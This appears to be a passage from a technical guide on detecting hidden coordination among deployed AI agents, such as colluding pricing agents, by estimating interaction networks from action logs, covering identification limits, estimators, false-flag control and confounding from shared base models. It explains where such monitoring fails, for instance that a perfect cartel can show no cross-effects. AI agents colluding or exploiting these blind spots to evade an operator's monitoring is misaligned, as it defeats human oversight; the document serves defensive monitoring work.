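| Agent 1 | 275/455 | 310/455 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 310/455 | 275/455 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 0 | 182/455 |

Agent 3's input affects no other agent, and no other agent's input affects agent 3, so agent 3 has no ties. This leaves agent 2 as agent 1's only possible tie, and since A4 makes agent 1's weights sum to one, W_12 = 1. Under A3, the table's symmetry implies that W is symmetric, so W_21 = 1.

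An isolated agent responds only to its own input, so agent 3 reveals β directly: 182/455 = 0.4. To find the other parameters, multiply the formula for Π by (I − ρW), which gives (I − ρW)Π = βI + γW. The top-left entry of this equation is

275/455 − ρ(310/455) = 0.4

and so ρ = 0.3. The entry to its right is

γ = 310/455 − 0.3(275/455) = 0.5

Agent 1 therefore raises its action by 0.3 for each unit of agent 2's action, and by another 0.5 for each unit of agent 2's input. The calculation requires agent 3, because without it the analyst would have only two distinct numbers, 275/455 and 310/455, from which to find the three unknowns ρ, γ and β.

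### Why near-identical agents are difficult

Agent 3 also gives the network the asymmetry that A5 requires. The diagonal entries of W² are 1 for agents 1 and 2, which have a two-way tie, and 0 for agent 3. The proof shows that if a small change in the parameters leaves Π unchanged, then for each agent the change in β plus c times the agent's diagonal entry must equal zero, where c is the same for every agent. If the diagonal entries are all equal, a change in β can offset changes in ρ and γ. If any two differ, both the change in β and c must be zero, and the remaining assumptions rule out any other change.

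A fleet of identical agents, all competing equally with one another, has no such asymmetry. Take three agents that each put a weight of 0.5 on each of the others, and keep ρ = 0.3, γ = 0.5 and β = 0.4. Each agent's input then raises its own action by 0.516 and every other agent's by 0.385. But the effects would be the same with ρ = 0, γ = 0.770 and β = 0.516, when the agents don't respond to one another's actions.

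The network itself can also be ambiguous. The 2019 version of *Identifying Network Ties from Panel Data* gives an example with five agents in a ring, each tied to its two neighbours. A network that instead ties each agent to the two it does not sit beside can produce the same reduced form, even though the two networks share no ties. The false network requires ρ = 1.5, however, so an analyst who insisted on A2 would reject it. The example of three identical agents shows more clearly why A5 matters, because both of its explanations satisfy the other assumptions.

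One solution is to add a copy of the agent with the same model and prompt but no contact with the others. If the copy raises its action by 0.4 for each unit of its input, then β = 0.4, and only ρ = 0.3 and γ = 0.5 fit the three original agents. This works only if the copy responds to its own input as the others respond to theirs, which is more plausible for near-identical agents than for most groups of people or firms.

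Near-identical agents often receive near-identical inputs. If ten pricing agents all buy from one supplier, their unit costs may rise and fall together, and then the analyst can't tell whose cost affected whose price. A longer log doesn't solve this, because Π itself can't be estimated.

A5 also fails when every tie runs one way, as when one agent gives instructions and the others only follow them. The analyst can still tell who the followers are, because the leader's input changes their actions, but can't separate their responses to the leader's action from their responses to the leader's input.

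The operator may not need the full network, especially if the agents are supposed to work alone. De Paula and colleagues note that a non-zero effect of one agent's input on another's action shows that some network effects exist. W and Π also share eigenvectors, so an analyst can rank agents by a standard measure of centrality without knowing the individual ties.

### The value of an input that affects only one agent

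The asymmetry requirement disappears if each input enters only its own agent's payoff, as section two's definition of an agent-specific input requires. Then γ = 0, and inverting the reduced form gives

Π⁻¹ = (I − ρW)/β

Every diagonal entry of Π⁻¹ equals 1/β. Dividing each row by its diagonal entry gives I − ρW, and the analyst can read the interaction matrix from that. This works even if β differs from agent to agent. There are then N² coefficients and N² unknowns (N(N − 1) ties and N values of β).

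If the agents should all have the same β, the analyst can also test whether γ = 0 by checking whether the diagonal entries of Π⁻¹ are all equal. In the three-agent example, where the true γ is 0.5, setting it to zero would give β = −0.16 for agents 1 and 2 but 0.4 for agent 3. It would also put the tie between agents 1 and 2 at 1.13, which violates A2.

Unfortunately, collusion can itself make γ non-zero. Return to Keppo and colleagues' theoretical market, in which seller i sells D − s·p_i + r·p_j units. If two sellers choose prices to maximise their joint profit, seller i's best price becomes

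p_i = (D + s·c_i)/(2s) + (r/s)·p_j − (r/2s)·c_j

The rival's cost now appears directly in each seller's equation, with β = ½, ρ = r/s and γ = −r/(2s). Then ρβ + γ = 0, so A3 fails. The reduced form is ½I, the same as it would be if the sellers had no ties.

Suppose r/(2s) = 0.4 and seller 1's cost rises by 1. If the sellers compete, seller 1's price rises by about 0.60 and seller 2's by about 0.24. If they collude perfectly, seller 1's price rises by 0.50 and seller 2's does not change. Seller 1's higher price gives the cartel a reason to raise seller 2's price, but the cartel also has a reason to lower it, to steer customers away from seller 1's costlier product. With linear demand these two effects cancel. An operator who took missing ties as a sign of innocence would therefore clear a perfect cartel. The absence of cross-effects is suspicious in a market where competition should produce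 them.

### Actions without inputs

If the log contains no inputs, the analyst has only the variation in the actions. Ten agents give 10 variances and 45 covariances, or 55 numbers. If ties can run in either direction with different strengths, there are 90 possible ties. Allowing each agent's marginal benefit to have its own variance brings the total to 100 unknowns, even if the benefits are independent. The average actions don't help, since they add 10 numbers but also 10 unknown average benefits. If the benefits are normally distributed, the actions contain no further information.

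Stronger assumptions reduce the count. If all the benefit variances are equal, directed ties still leave 91 unknowns. If ties are symmetric but the variances differ, there are 55 unknowns for 55 numbers, which is no guarantee of a single solution. With symmetric ties and equal, independent variances there are only 46 unknowns, and the solution is unique. Writing Σ for the table of variances and covariances and σ² for the common variance of the benefits, the model implies

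Σ = σ²(I − ρW)⁻², so I − ρW = σΣ^(−½)

When the reactions die out, all eigenvalues of I − ρW are positive, and Σ^(−½) is the only matrix square root of Σ⁻¹ whose eigenvalues are all positive. The diagonal of Σ^(−½) gives σ, because every diagonal entry of I − ρW equals one.

However, assuming symmetry can determine which network is recovered. Suppose three agents form a one-way ring: agent 1 responds to agent 2, agent 2 to agent 3 and agent 3 to agent 1, each with a strength of 0.3. With equal, independent benefit variances, every pair of actions has a correlation of about 0.38. Reversing the ring produces exactly the same variances and covariances. A network in which every agent responds to both of the others with a strength of about 0.157 also produces them, if the benefit variance is about 4% smaller. An analyst who assumed symmetry would recover this last network with a perfect fit and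 have no way to discover that the influence ran one way around a ring.

*Identification and Inference in Nonlinear Dynamic Network Models* (2026) gives a more general result. When all the agents have the same variance and every pair has the same covariance, relabelling the agents leaves the data unchanged, so the data can't show which agent occupies which place in the network. One of the paper's conditions for recovering the network is that the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are all different. With more than two such agents, the matrix has repeated eigenvalues, so this condition also fails.

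More flexible methods do not remove the ambiguity. *Learning to Infer Structures of Network Games* (2022) proposes a way to learn the network without knowing the agents' utility function. But if two networks imply the same pattern of actions, any method for choosing between them must use information other than the actions. The second version of Leng and colleagues' method assumes that connected agents have similar marginal benefits. This may be reasonable for friends or neighbouring households, but it could lead an operator to infer ties between agents merely because they share a language model.

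### Zeros in the inverse covariance matrix

A common shortcut is to invert the covariance matrix and treat its zeros as missing ties. For normally distributed actions, a zero means that two agents' actions are unrelated once all the other agents' actions are held fixed. De Paula and colleagues point out that this is a different object from the network. With Σ_ε as the covariance matrix of the unobserved influences, the inverse covariance matrix of the actions is

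(I − ρW)ᵀ Σ_ε⁻¹ (I − ρW)

In the earlier line of three agents, with substitute ties of −0.3 and a benefit variance of one, this formula gives 0.09 for agents 1 and 3, so the shortcut would falsely indicate a tie between them. The value is nonzero because both agents influence agent 2. If agent 2's action is fixed and agent 1 is acting more, one likely explanation is that agent 3 is acting less.

The inverse covariance can also miss real ties. Suppose agent 1 raises its action by 0.3 for each unit of agent 2's action, while agent 2 lowers its action by 0.3 for each unit of agent 1's. If their benefits are independent and have equal variance, the two effects cancel and the pair's entry in the inverse covariance is zero, even though each agent responds to the other.

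### A checklist for the data at hand

1. **Decide what you need to know.** If the agents should have no influence on one another at all, look for non-zero cross-effects in Π. You may not need the individual ties.
2. **Look for an input for each agent.** Put the inputs in a table with one column per agent and one row per instance. If the table's rank is lower than the number of agents, you can't estimate Π. If the columns are highly correlated, you will need far more data.
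3. **Ask what else moves with the inputs.** If unit costs rise on the same days as software updates, the cross-effects may come from the updates.
4. **Count the instances between changes to the agents or the network.** Ordinary regression needs many more instances than agents. With fewer, you will need additional assumptions, such as that most ties are zero.
5. **Decide whether each input affects only its own agent.** If you have good reason to think so, invert Π. Check whether the agents can see one another's inputs, and remember that colluding sellers may respond to one another's costs.
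6. **If inputs may affect other agents directly, look for asymmetry.** At least two agents must differ in the strength of their two-way ties. If you can't be confident that they do, add an isolated copy.
7. **Consider the signs of the ties.** If the deployment could contain both complements and substitutes, expect up to two candidate networks and report both.
8. **If you have only actions, justify symmetric ties and equal, independent benefit variances from outside the data.** If you can't, the log will not identify the network, and you should look for inputs before trying a more sophisticated estimator.
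9. **Test the procedure on invented data.** Simulate the coalition you are worried about, calculate the Π or Σ it would produce, and search from many starting points for a different network that fits equally well. If you find one, your real data could not rule it out either.

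## Estimating the network and counting its errors

Data that pass these checks can identify the network in principle, but an operator has only a finite log, so any estimate will contain errors. Three estimators cover the main situations. One needs only actions, one also needs inputs, and one is trained on examples in which the network is known. Each returns a table of weights, and the operator must decide which to treat as links.

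### Estimating from actions alone

When the log contains only actions, the operator can use the method of Leng and colleagues. It uses the first section's notation, in which βG is the interaction matrix and β sets the sign and overall strength of the ties. Let A be a table of actions, with one row per agent and one column per instance, and let B be a table of the same size for the unobserved marginal benefits. The method finds the G and B that minimise

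‖(I − βG)A − B‖² + θ₁‖G‖² + θ₂‖B‖²

where ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries. The first term is zero when every action is an exact best response. The second spreads the weights more evenly across pairs. The third keeps the marginal benefits small, because otherwise some choice of B would make any network fit perfectly.

G must be symmetric, with no negative entries and zeros on the diagonal, and its entries must add up to the number of agents. The last condition rules out an empty network. The problem is convex, so standard software can find the best solution without stopping at a worse one. The second version of the method, which assumes that connected agents have similar marginal benefits, does not have this guarantee.

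For a given network, the best B is (I − βG)A/(1 + θ₂). Substituting this into the objective leaves a multiple of ‖(I − βG)A‖² plus the penalty on G. The method therefore looks for the network that leaves the least behaviour for the agents' own marginal benefits to explain.

The constraints rule out one-way influence and mixtures of complements and substitutes, either of which an operator might face.

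The operator also has to supply β, and a bad choice can produce the wrong network however long the log is. Take the earlier line of three agents, with substitute ties of −0.3 between neighbours and independent, equally variable marginal benefits. Since the entries of G must add up to 3, the true β is −0.4. With unlimited data and θ₁ set to zero, the results are:

| β supplied | Network returned |
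|---|---|
| −0.4 | The correct line |
| −0.8 | The line, plus a false tie between agents 1 and 3 about 18% as strong as the real ones |
| +0.4 | A single tie, between agents 1 and 3 |

With the wrong sign, the method finds only the pair that has no tie.

Leng and colleagues simulated 20 players in 50 games, using three kinds of random network in which all ties were complements. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real tie scores higher than a randomly chosen pair without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The method generally beat both plain correlation and a version of the graphical lasso, which estimates a sparse inverse covariance matrix. It did better with stronger ties and more games, and worse in dense networks. But the reported results use the penalties that gave the best average score against the true networks, which an operator would not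 have.

The results on real data are weaker. For 182 households in an Indian village, Leng and colleagues treated decisions about rooms, beds and other facilities as 31 games, and compared the inferred ties with self-reported friendships. Their method had an AUC of 0.576, compared with 0.525 for correlation. For 235 countries, they inferred ties from imports and exports in 2008 and compared them with trade volumes in 2002. The AUC was 0.677, compared with 0.523 for correlation.

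The known networks appear to have guided the tuning here too. Leng and colleagues searched over a range of values for β, report the settings that performed best, and describe no separate network for choosing them. In the village, one version of the method did best with β = 0.1 and the other with β = 2.6, though their AUCs differed by only 0.001. Setting β to 2.6 also violates the model's stability condition. The entries of G add up to the number of agents, so G's largest eigenvalue is at least one and the spectral radius of βG is at least 2.6. The village score is therefore weak evidence that the households were playing this game.

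### Estimating from actions and inputs

If each agent has its own input, the operator can use the estimator in *Identifying Network Ties from Panel Data*. As in the previous section, W is the network, ρ is the strength of responses to other agents' actions, β is the effect of an agent's own input, and γ is the strength of responses to other agents' inputs.

Regressing each agent's action on everyone else's gives biased estimates because influence runs both ways. If two agents each respond to the other with a strength of 0.3, and their marginal benefits are independent and equally variable, the regression estimates that strength as 0.55. Using inputs avoids this bias because they change for reasons outside the game.

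De Paula and colleagues start from the part of each action that the model leaves unexplained:

e_t = a_t − ρWa_t − βx_t − γWx_t

With the right parameters, no agent's input should be correlated with any agent's unexplained part. With N agents this gives N² conditions. The estimator collects the violations in a list g and minimises

g′g + p₁ Σ|W_ij| + p₂ Σ W_ij²

The p₁ penalty sets small weights to exactly zero. The p₂ penalty makes the choice of links more reliable when explanatory variables are correlated. The full name of the method is the adaptive elastic net generalised method of moments, and it has three steps:

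1. Estimate W, ρ, β and γ with both penalties.
2. Estimate them again, with a heavier p₁ penalty on links that looked weak in the first step.
3. Keep the links that survived and re-estimate their strengths without penalties.

For any given ρ, β and γ, the unexplained part is linear in W, so a fast algorithm can find the weights and the slower search covers only those three numbers. De Paula and colleagues choose the penalties with the Bayesian information criterion, which balances fit against the number of links. This method doesn't require a known network, unlike the tuning in the village example.

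With 50 agents there are 2,453 unknowns. If most ties are zero, the penalised method can work with fewer instances than ordinary regression, because the number it needs depends roughly on the number of real links. One of de Paula and colleagues' test networks, based on friendships among 70 students at an Illinois high school, has about 370 effective unknowns. Five periods provide 350 observed actions, and 25 periods provide 1,750.

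They simulated data on this network, an Indian village network, and two invented ones. With only five periods, the method correctly left out over 95% of absent links in every network. (Their introduction gives a more cautious figure of 85%.) With 25 periods, it found at least 85% of the links stronger than 0.3 in each network, averaged over the simulations.

Those averages don't show how poorly the method detects weak links. In the school network with 25 periods, it missed most links weaker than 0.5. With 150 periods, it found nearly all links above 0.5 and most at 0.375, but none below 0.25. About 80% of the school's links are weak, so even with 100 periods the method recovered only 30% of all links.

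The estimate also exaggerated the links it did find. The school network has 61 strong links, but the estimate had 113. The implementation requires each agent's weights to add up to one, so when weak links disappear from the estimate, their weight shifts to the remaining links. An operator could easily mistake an agent with many weak, ordinary links for one with a close partner.

The same requirement causes a worse problem when agents are supposed to work alone, because weights that add up to one can't all be zero, so every agent gets at least one link. De Paula and colleagues removed isolated people from their test networks for this reason. An operator who expects most agents to be isolated should keep the requirement only for one agent known to have ties, or test the cross-effects directly.

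More encouragingly, the method correctly identified the three most influential people or households in both real-world networks. In the village, accuracy improved quickly when the researcher already knew the ties of a few well-connected households. Operators often have this kind of knowledge. For example, if two agents share no resource or channel, the operator can set their tie to zero in advance.

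### Tax competition among US states

De Paula and colleagues' main application shows what an estimated network looks like when nobody knows the true one. Economists have long suspected that governors react to taxes in other states, and have usually assumed they react to neighboring states. De Paula and colleagues instead estimated the network from two-year changes in taxes per person in the 48 mainland states between 1962 and 2015. Their inputs included income, unemployment and the age of the population.

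The estimated strength of influence was 0.452, with a standard error of 0.132, which means a state raises its taxes by about 45 cents when the weighted average increase among the states it follows goes up by a dollar. The network has 49 links, compared with 214 in the map of neighbouring states, and only nine of the 49 join neighbours. Most influence runs one way. Twenty states influence no other state, while Alabama influences five.

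Links were more common between states that are close together, even if they share no border. They were less common between states whose governors belonged to the same party. De Paula and colleagues think this is because voters compare their governor with governors of the other party. Tax havens had little influence.

The method found 49 links, but it could not have returned fewer than 48, because every state's weights must add up to one. The true network may contain many weaker links that the method set to zero. But when de Paula and colleagues simulated data using the map of neighbours as the true network, the method found 89% of the strong links and 72% of the weak ones, and added no false links. This suggests that the method would have found a neighbour-based network if there had been one. The simulation is weaker evidence for each of the 40 links between states that don't share a border.

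Predictions depend on the choice of network. If South Carolina raised its taxes by 10%, the average increase across states would be three times as large under the estimated network as under the map of neighbours. De Paula and colleagues also describe a use closer to hidden coordination. Fetzer and colleagues (2021) studied the handover of security from international to Afghan forces, where insurgents had good reason to hide how they moved between districts. The method let the researchers account for that movement without observing it.

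### Learning from solved examples

The third estimator doesn't require the payoff function. In *Learning to Infer Structures of Network Games*, Rossi and colleagues train a neural network on action tables, each matched with a known network. The model compares agents across all games and scores each pair. Training adjusts the model until its scores match the known ties. It can then score a new group of agents, even one of a different size. The order in which the agents and games are listed doesn't affect the scores.

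The method needs training examples in which the network is already known. For each kind of simulated game, Rossi and colleagues used 850 networks for training, 50 for validation and 100 for testing. On real data, they used 40 Indian villages for training, three for validation and five for testing. They also used 5,000 groups of users of the review site Yelp, treating average ratings in 22 business categories as the actions and social connections as the ties.

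"Detecting Hidden Coordination Among AI Agents from Their Actions" retested Leng and colleagues' method under the same conditions, tuning it on separate networks. The table lists the original AUCs beside the new ones. The two papers use different versions of the graphical lasso.

| Method | One village, original test | World trade, original test | Five villages, retest | Yelp, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
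| Correlation | 0.525 | 0.523 | 0.582 | 0.622 |
| Graphical lasso | 0.564 | 0.570 | 0.582 | 0.652 |
| Leng and colleagues, independent benefits | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.556 | 0.680 |
| Leng and colleagues, similar benefits | 0.576 | 0.677 | 0.579 | 0.631 |
| Rossi and colleagues | n/a | n/a | 0.632 | 0.706 |

In the village retest, neither version of the game-based method beat plain correlation, though the differences are small and the standard errors are between 0.01 and 0.02. The learned mapping did best on both datasets, but 0.632 is a poor score for identifying particular pairs.

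The learned mapping also picks up the typical shape of its training networks. Rossi and colleagues warn that if these are all of one type, its predictions will probably be of that type too. For AI agents, the obvious source of training examples would be simulated deployments with planted coalitions. The detector would then be tuned to coalitions like the planted ones and might miss a real one that behaved differently.

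More recent work has extended these methods but has not resolved this problem. *Learning Graph Topology with Functional Priors via Bilevel Optimization* (2026) builds a network game into the estimation and uses simulated actions to compare the result with a quadratic-game method. Its assumptions favour networks with a few hubs, and giving those assumptions more weight substantially improved AUC when the true network had hubs. The assumptions would help if one agent directs many others, but could mislead if a coalition has no leader. *Estimation of Spatial and Temporal Autoregressive Effects using LASSO* (2025) estimates an unknown network together with the effects of earlier periods, using hourly air pollution as its example. An operator whose agents remember earlier rounds needs a similar method.

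### Which estimator to choose

| Situation | Choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent has its own input, and instances far outnumber agents | Ordinary regression for the total effects, then the inversion described earlier if inputs affect only their own agents | Too many false links if each pair gets its own test |
| Each agent has its own input, but instances are limited and ties are few | De Paula and colleagues | Missing weak links and exaggerating strong ones |
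| Only actions, with good reason to assume symmetric ties of one sign | Leng and colleagues | A wrong β |
| Many solved examples that resemble the deployment | Rossi and colleagues | A coalition unlike the examples |
| Only actions and no outside knowledge | None of these | A convincing but arbitrary network |

Plain correlation is a useful baseline to run alongside whichever method you choose. If the sophisticated method doesn't beat it on simulated data from your own deployment, you have little reason to trust the extra assumptions.

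### Dense and uniform networks

A network can pass every identification check and still be almost impossible to estimate. Econometricians call this weak identification, and it happens when different parameter values produce data so similar that noise hides the difference.

Hayes and Levin (2024), in *Peer effects in the linear-in-means model may be inestimable even when identified*, study the linear-in-means model with averages taken over each person's neighbours. If characteristics are unrelated to the network and everyone's number of neighbours keeps growing, these averages become more alike. The average of four independent inputs has half the standard deviation of a single input, and the average of 100 has a tenth. Once the averages are nearly the same for everyone, the reflection problem returns.

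*Weak Identification in Peer Effects Estimation* (Wang and Jadbabaie, 2025) analyses two common estimators. Ordinary least squares generally overstates the strength of peer effects, and a larger network doesn't remove the bias. Two-stage least squares, which uses the characteristics of neighbours' neighbours as an outside source of variation, can still converge to the true value, but slowly. In a random network of n people with d neighbours each, its typical error is roughly proportional to d/√n, provided d is much smaller than √n. In a network of 10,000, moving from 4 neighbours to 40 makes that error about ten times as large.

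Very sparse networks also cause problems. Canen and Chadha (2026), in *Empirical Challenges with Peers-of-Peers Instruments in the Linear-In-Means Model*, point out that if most people have no neighbours, hardly anyone has neighbours of neighbours. They reanalysed a study of alliances and rivalries in the Second Congo War with a method that remains valid when neighbours of neighbours supply little variation. The confidence intervals became much wider and included zero. An operator with agent-specific inputs is better off, because the direct neighbours' inputs can supply the variation.

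All three papers assume the researcher knows the network. An operator who doesn't know it faces a related problem, because influence spread over many ties leaves each tie very weak. Suppose 50 agents each have a total response of 0.3 to the others, and inputs and unexplained influences are independent with variance one. A one-unit increase in an agent's input directly raises its own action by one unit and has no direct effect on the other agents' actions.

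If each agent responds to two neighbours in a ring, one agent's input changes each neighbour's action by about 0.16, and the operator needs roughly 230 instances for this effect to equal two standard errors. If each agent responds equally to all 49 others, the effect on each is about 0.009, and the operator needs roughly 53,000 instances to reach the same threshold. A pricing agent that sets one price an hour would take six years to produce them.

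Wang and Jadbabaie suggest replacing averages with sums, which avoids the problem as long as agents differ enough in how many neighbours they have. Sums are appropriate only if agents respond to totals. An agent queuing for compute plausibly does, because ten other requests delay it more than one does, but a pricing agent that follows the average market price does not. Canen and Chadha similarly point out that rescaling a network can stabilise the estimate but changes what the estimated number means.

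### From weights to declared links

Suppose the operator has a score for each pair of agents and flags every pair whose score is above some threshold. Fifty agents make 50 × 49/2 = 1,225 pairs. Suppose ten of those pairs have ties, and the test detects 80% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the pairs without ties.

| | Real tie | No tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 61 | 69 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 1,154 | 1,156 |
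| Total | 10 | 1,215 | 1,225 |

Only about one flag in nine is right, because a 5% error rate across 1,215 innocent pairs produces about 61 false flags. If the operator tests each direction separately, the number of tests doubles, and so does the number of false flags.

The flags still have some value. A flagged pair has an almost 12% chance of having a tie, compared with 0.8% for a randomly chosen pair before the test. That would justify reading the messages of the 69 flagged pairs if doing so takes little effort, but not shutting the agents down.

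The example also assumes more accurate detection than the real-data results above show. If the scores of tied and untied pairs follow bell curves with equal spread, detecting 80% of ties with a 5% false-positive rate requires an AUC of about 0.96. With Leng and colleagues' village AUC of 0.576, the same false-positive rate would detect only about 8% of ties. The operator would get 61 false flags and probably one correct one. Detecting 80% of ties would mean flagging about 72% of the untied pairs.

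A very low error rate can still produce many false links. In De Paula and colleagues' school simulation with 100 periods, 87 links that don't exist each appeared in at least 5% of the simulated runs. They are only 1.9% of the 4,534 absent links, but they outnumber the network's 61 strong links.

### Controlling the share of false flags

The most direct remedy is a stricter threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sets one designed to limit the expected share of flags that are false. It sorts the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, where q is the tolerated share of false flags, and flags the first k pairs. With 1,225 tests and q = 10%, flagging eight pairs requires the eighth p-value to be at most about 0.00065.

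If the ten real ties in the example are all equally strong, the stricter threshold would detect only about 1.6 of them on average, instead of eight. Detecting eight with about one false flag would take roughly 2.3 times as many instances. An operator who can't collect more data has to choose between missing most ties and investigating many innocent pairs.

The procedure also requires valid p-values. The scores from Leng and colleagues' method and from the learned mapping are not p-values. De Paula and colleagues' third step gives standard errors, but only for links already selected using the same data, which can make those links look stronger than they are. One solution is to select links on one half of the log and test them on the other. Another is to repeatedly shift each agent's record in time by a different random amount and rerun the estimator, then count how often scores as high as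 the real ones appear when no agent can be responding to another's current action.

The tests are not independent either, since pairs share agents. A stricter version of the procedure allows for any kind of dependence, but with 1,225 tests it divides each threshold by about 7.7.

### Repeating the estimate on parts of the log

An operator can also check whether a link depends on a few unusual instances. The operator estimates the network 100 times, each time from a different random half of the log, and keeps only the links that appear in at least, say, 80 of the estimates. If agents remember earlier rounds, each half should consist of whole days or weeks rather than single rounds.

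This procedure is called stability selection. If the estimates contain q links on average out of m possible pairs, and the operator keeps the links that appear in at least a share π of them, the expected number of false links is at most q²/((2π − 1)m). With 1,225 pairs, 27 links per estimate and π = 0.8, the bound is about one. The bound holds if all untied pairs are equally likely to be selected by mistake and the estimator is no worse than guessing.

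A false tie can be stable if the model is wrong. In the three-agent line, an operator who supplied a positive β would find the false tie between agents 1 and 3 in nearly every half of a long log.

### Testing groups instead of pairs

The operator often cares more about whether a group is coordinating than about individual pairs. Suppose the operator suspects the five agents supplied by one vendor, which have 20 one-way effects among them. If each estimated effect is only one standard error from zero, testing them separately won't detect any of them. But if the estimates have independent errors and the same sign, their average is about 4.5 of its own standard errors from zero, so a single test of the average can detect the group's coordination.

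The operator must choose the group before looking at the actions, for example by vendor, shared credentials or access to a common tool. Fifty agents can form 2,118,760 different groups of five, and testing them all at the 5% level would produce over 100,000 false alarms.

An even broader test checks whether any agent influences any other. *Testing for Peer Effects without Specifying the Network Structure* (2023) develops one that allows for permanent differences between individuals and for shocks that affect everyone equally. It can detect influence unless every individual affects every other equally. That exception may be useful to an operator, because the test should not flag identical agents that compete equally for one pool of compute. It could still flag agents that compete unequally for legitimate reasons.

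The arrangement of the flagged links can also reveal a coalition. Suppose the ten real ties in the example are all the pairs within one group of five agents. The eight detected ties then fall among those five agents, while the 61 false ones are scattered across all 50. If false flags occur independently, the chance that at least one of the two million possible groups of five contains eight or more of them is about 0.3%. The operator could be fairly confident about the coalition even though most of the individual flags are wrong. But false flags may well not be independent, because five agents that share a language model or a data feed can produce a dense cluster of links without responding to one another.

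## Separating influence from common shocks

Suppose two agents don't interact, but half the variance of each one's action comes from a shared cause, such as a news feed that both read. The other half is independent. Their actions then have a correlation of 0.5.

An analyst who fits a symmetric network with no common shocks will attribute this correlation of 0.5 to a tie between the agents. If each agent responds to the other with strength g, and their marginal benefits are independent and equally variable, the model implies a correlation of 2g/(1 + g²). Setting this equal to 0.5 gives g² − 4g + 1 = 0, whose only solution below one is 2 − √3, or about 0.27. The false model reproduces the variances and the covariance exactly, so a test of fit can't detect the mistake, and a longer log will only make the analyst more confident that the tie exists.

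If five agents share the cause, the same model gives all ten pairs a tie of about 0.13, so the operator would see what looks like a coalition of all five.

Common shocks can also hide real ties. The actions of the two agents from the first section, with a substitute tie of −0.3, would be uncorrelated if their marginal benefits had a correlation of 0.55. An operator who knows that the agents share a data feed therefore still doesn't know whether the estimated ties are too strong or too weak.

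### What AI agents share

These are the correlated effects that Manski distinguished from real influence, and AI agents have more sources of them than most groups of people or firms. Reid and colleagues list a shared base model, training heritage and prompting as reasons agents' outputs and errors become correlated. A shared base model, even one that never changes, makes agents' actions rise and fall together because the agents react similarly to new events. A constant tendency to charge high prices would only raise each agent's average.

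| Shared cause | Pattern in the log | Records that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Similar reactions to each new situation | Model names and versions |
| System prompt (an agent's standing instructions) | Similar reactions, with a jump when someone edits the prompt | Prompt history |
| Retrieval source, such as a shared database | Joint moves when its contents change | Query logs |
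| Market news | Joint moves soon after publication | Time-stamped news |
| Software update | A lasting jump on one date | Release dates |
| Equal starting budgets | Agents reach their limits at about the same time | Balances and quotas |

Identical starting conditions are an easily overlooked cause of shared movement. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with language-model traders. They attribute most of the movement shared across model families to the traders' identical starting portfolios, because the traders reached their cash and inventory limits at similar times.

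Ross and colleagues also show that a shared feed can strongly affect trading. In one experiment, every trader received eight comments per round claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. When language models made up the whole market, the average gap between the price and the true value was five to seven times the gap in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 placed 42% of its orders in the right direction, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. Someone reading a log of these orders could easily suspect a conspiracy to depress the price, although the traders were only following the same bad advice.

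### How similarly language models behave

The largest body of evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, which language models answer separately. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions on one leaderboard, they did so about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher for pairs from the same company and, on the second leaderboard, for pairs with the same base architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

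Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and calculated each model's error by subtracting a human rating from the model's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates how alike the models are, because any quirk in the human's rating enters both models' errors.

Accurate models agree more often simply because they are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

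κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

The chance term is the agreement expected between two independent models with the same accuracies, so κ is zero if the models agree only as much as their accuracies imply. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. More accurate models had higher κ, so their mistakes were more alike.

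An operator also needs to know how alike two copies of the same model are. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) ran four small model families separately on true-or-false-style questions and recorded each run's errors. On average, errors correlated at 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, which makes outputs more random, lowered the correlation between copies of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.85 to 0.54. Preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one pair of 8-billion-parameter models that differed only in this step.

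The trades in the experiment by Ross and colleagues are closer to the actions in a network game. Seven models chose trades in 64 scenarios, and the researchers removed each model's response to the gap between the price and the asset's true value. The models shared about half of the remaining variance (0.010 out of 0.021), as in the opening example.

The 0.48 correlation needs two adjustments before an operator uses it. Ross and colleagues averaged five trades per scenario, which removes much of the randomness in individual decisions. If all the unshared variance came from that randomness, the correlation between single trades would be only about 0.15, so the single-trade correlation lies between 0.15 and 0.48. The scenarios also varied in price momentum, volatility and analysts' views, and the researchers did not remove the models' responses to these. An operator who logs such variables could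 account for part of the shared movement.

Using different vendors doesn't guarantee independence. Ross and colleagues found that the models' general capability predicted how similarly they traded. Having the same provider did not, though only a few of the 21 model pairs shared one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families may overstate a system's real diversity.

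Ross and colleagues write the unexplained part of an agent's action as the sum of a shock to the whole population, a shock to its model family and a component of its own. If these are independent, the correlation between agents from different families equals the population shock's share of the variance, and the extra correlation between agents from the same family equals the family shock's share. Applied to the averages from Begin and colleagues, this method attributes 40% of the variance to causes common to all four families, 28% to the family and 32% to the individual run. These shares describe errors on test questions, so an operator should recalculate them from the deployment's own actions.

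### Shocks that are unrelated to the inputs

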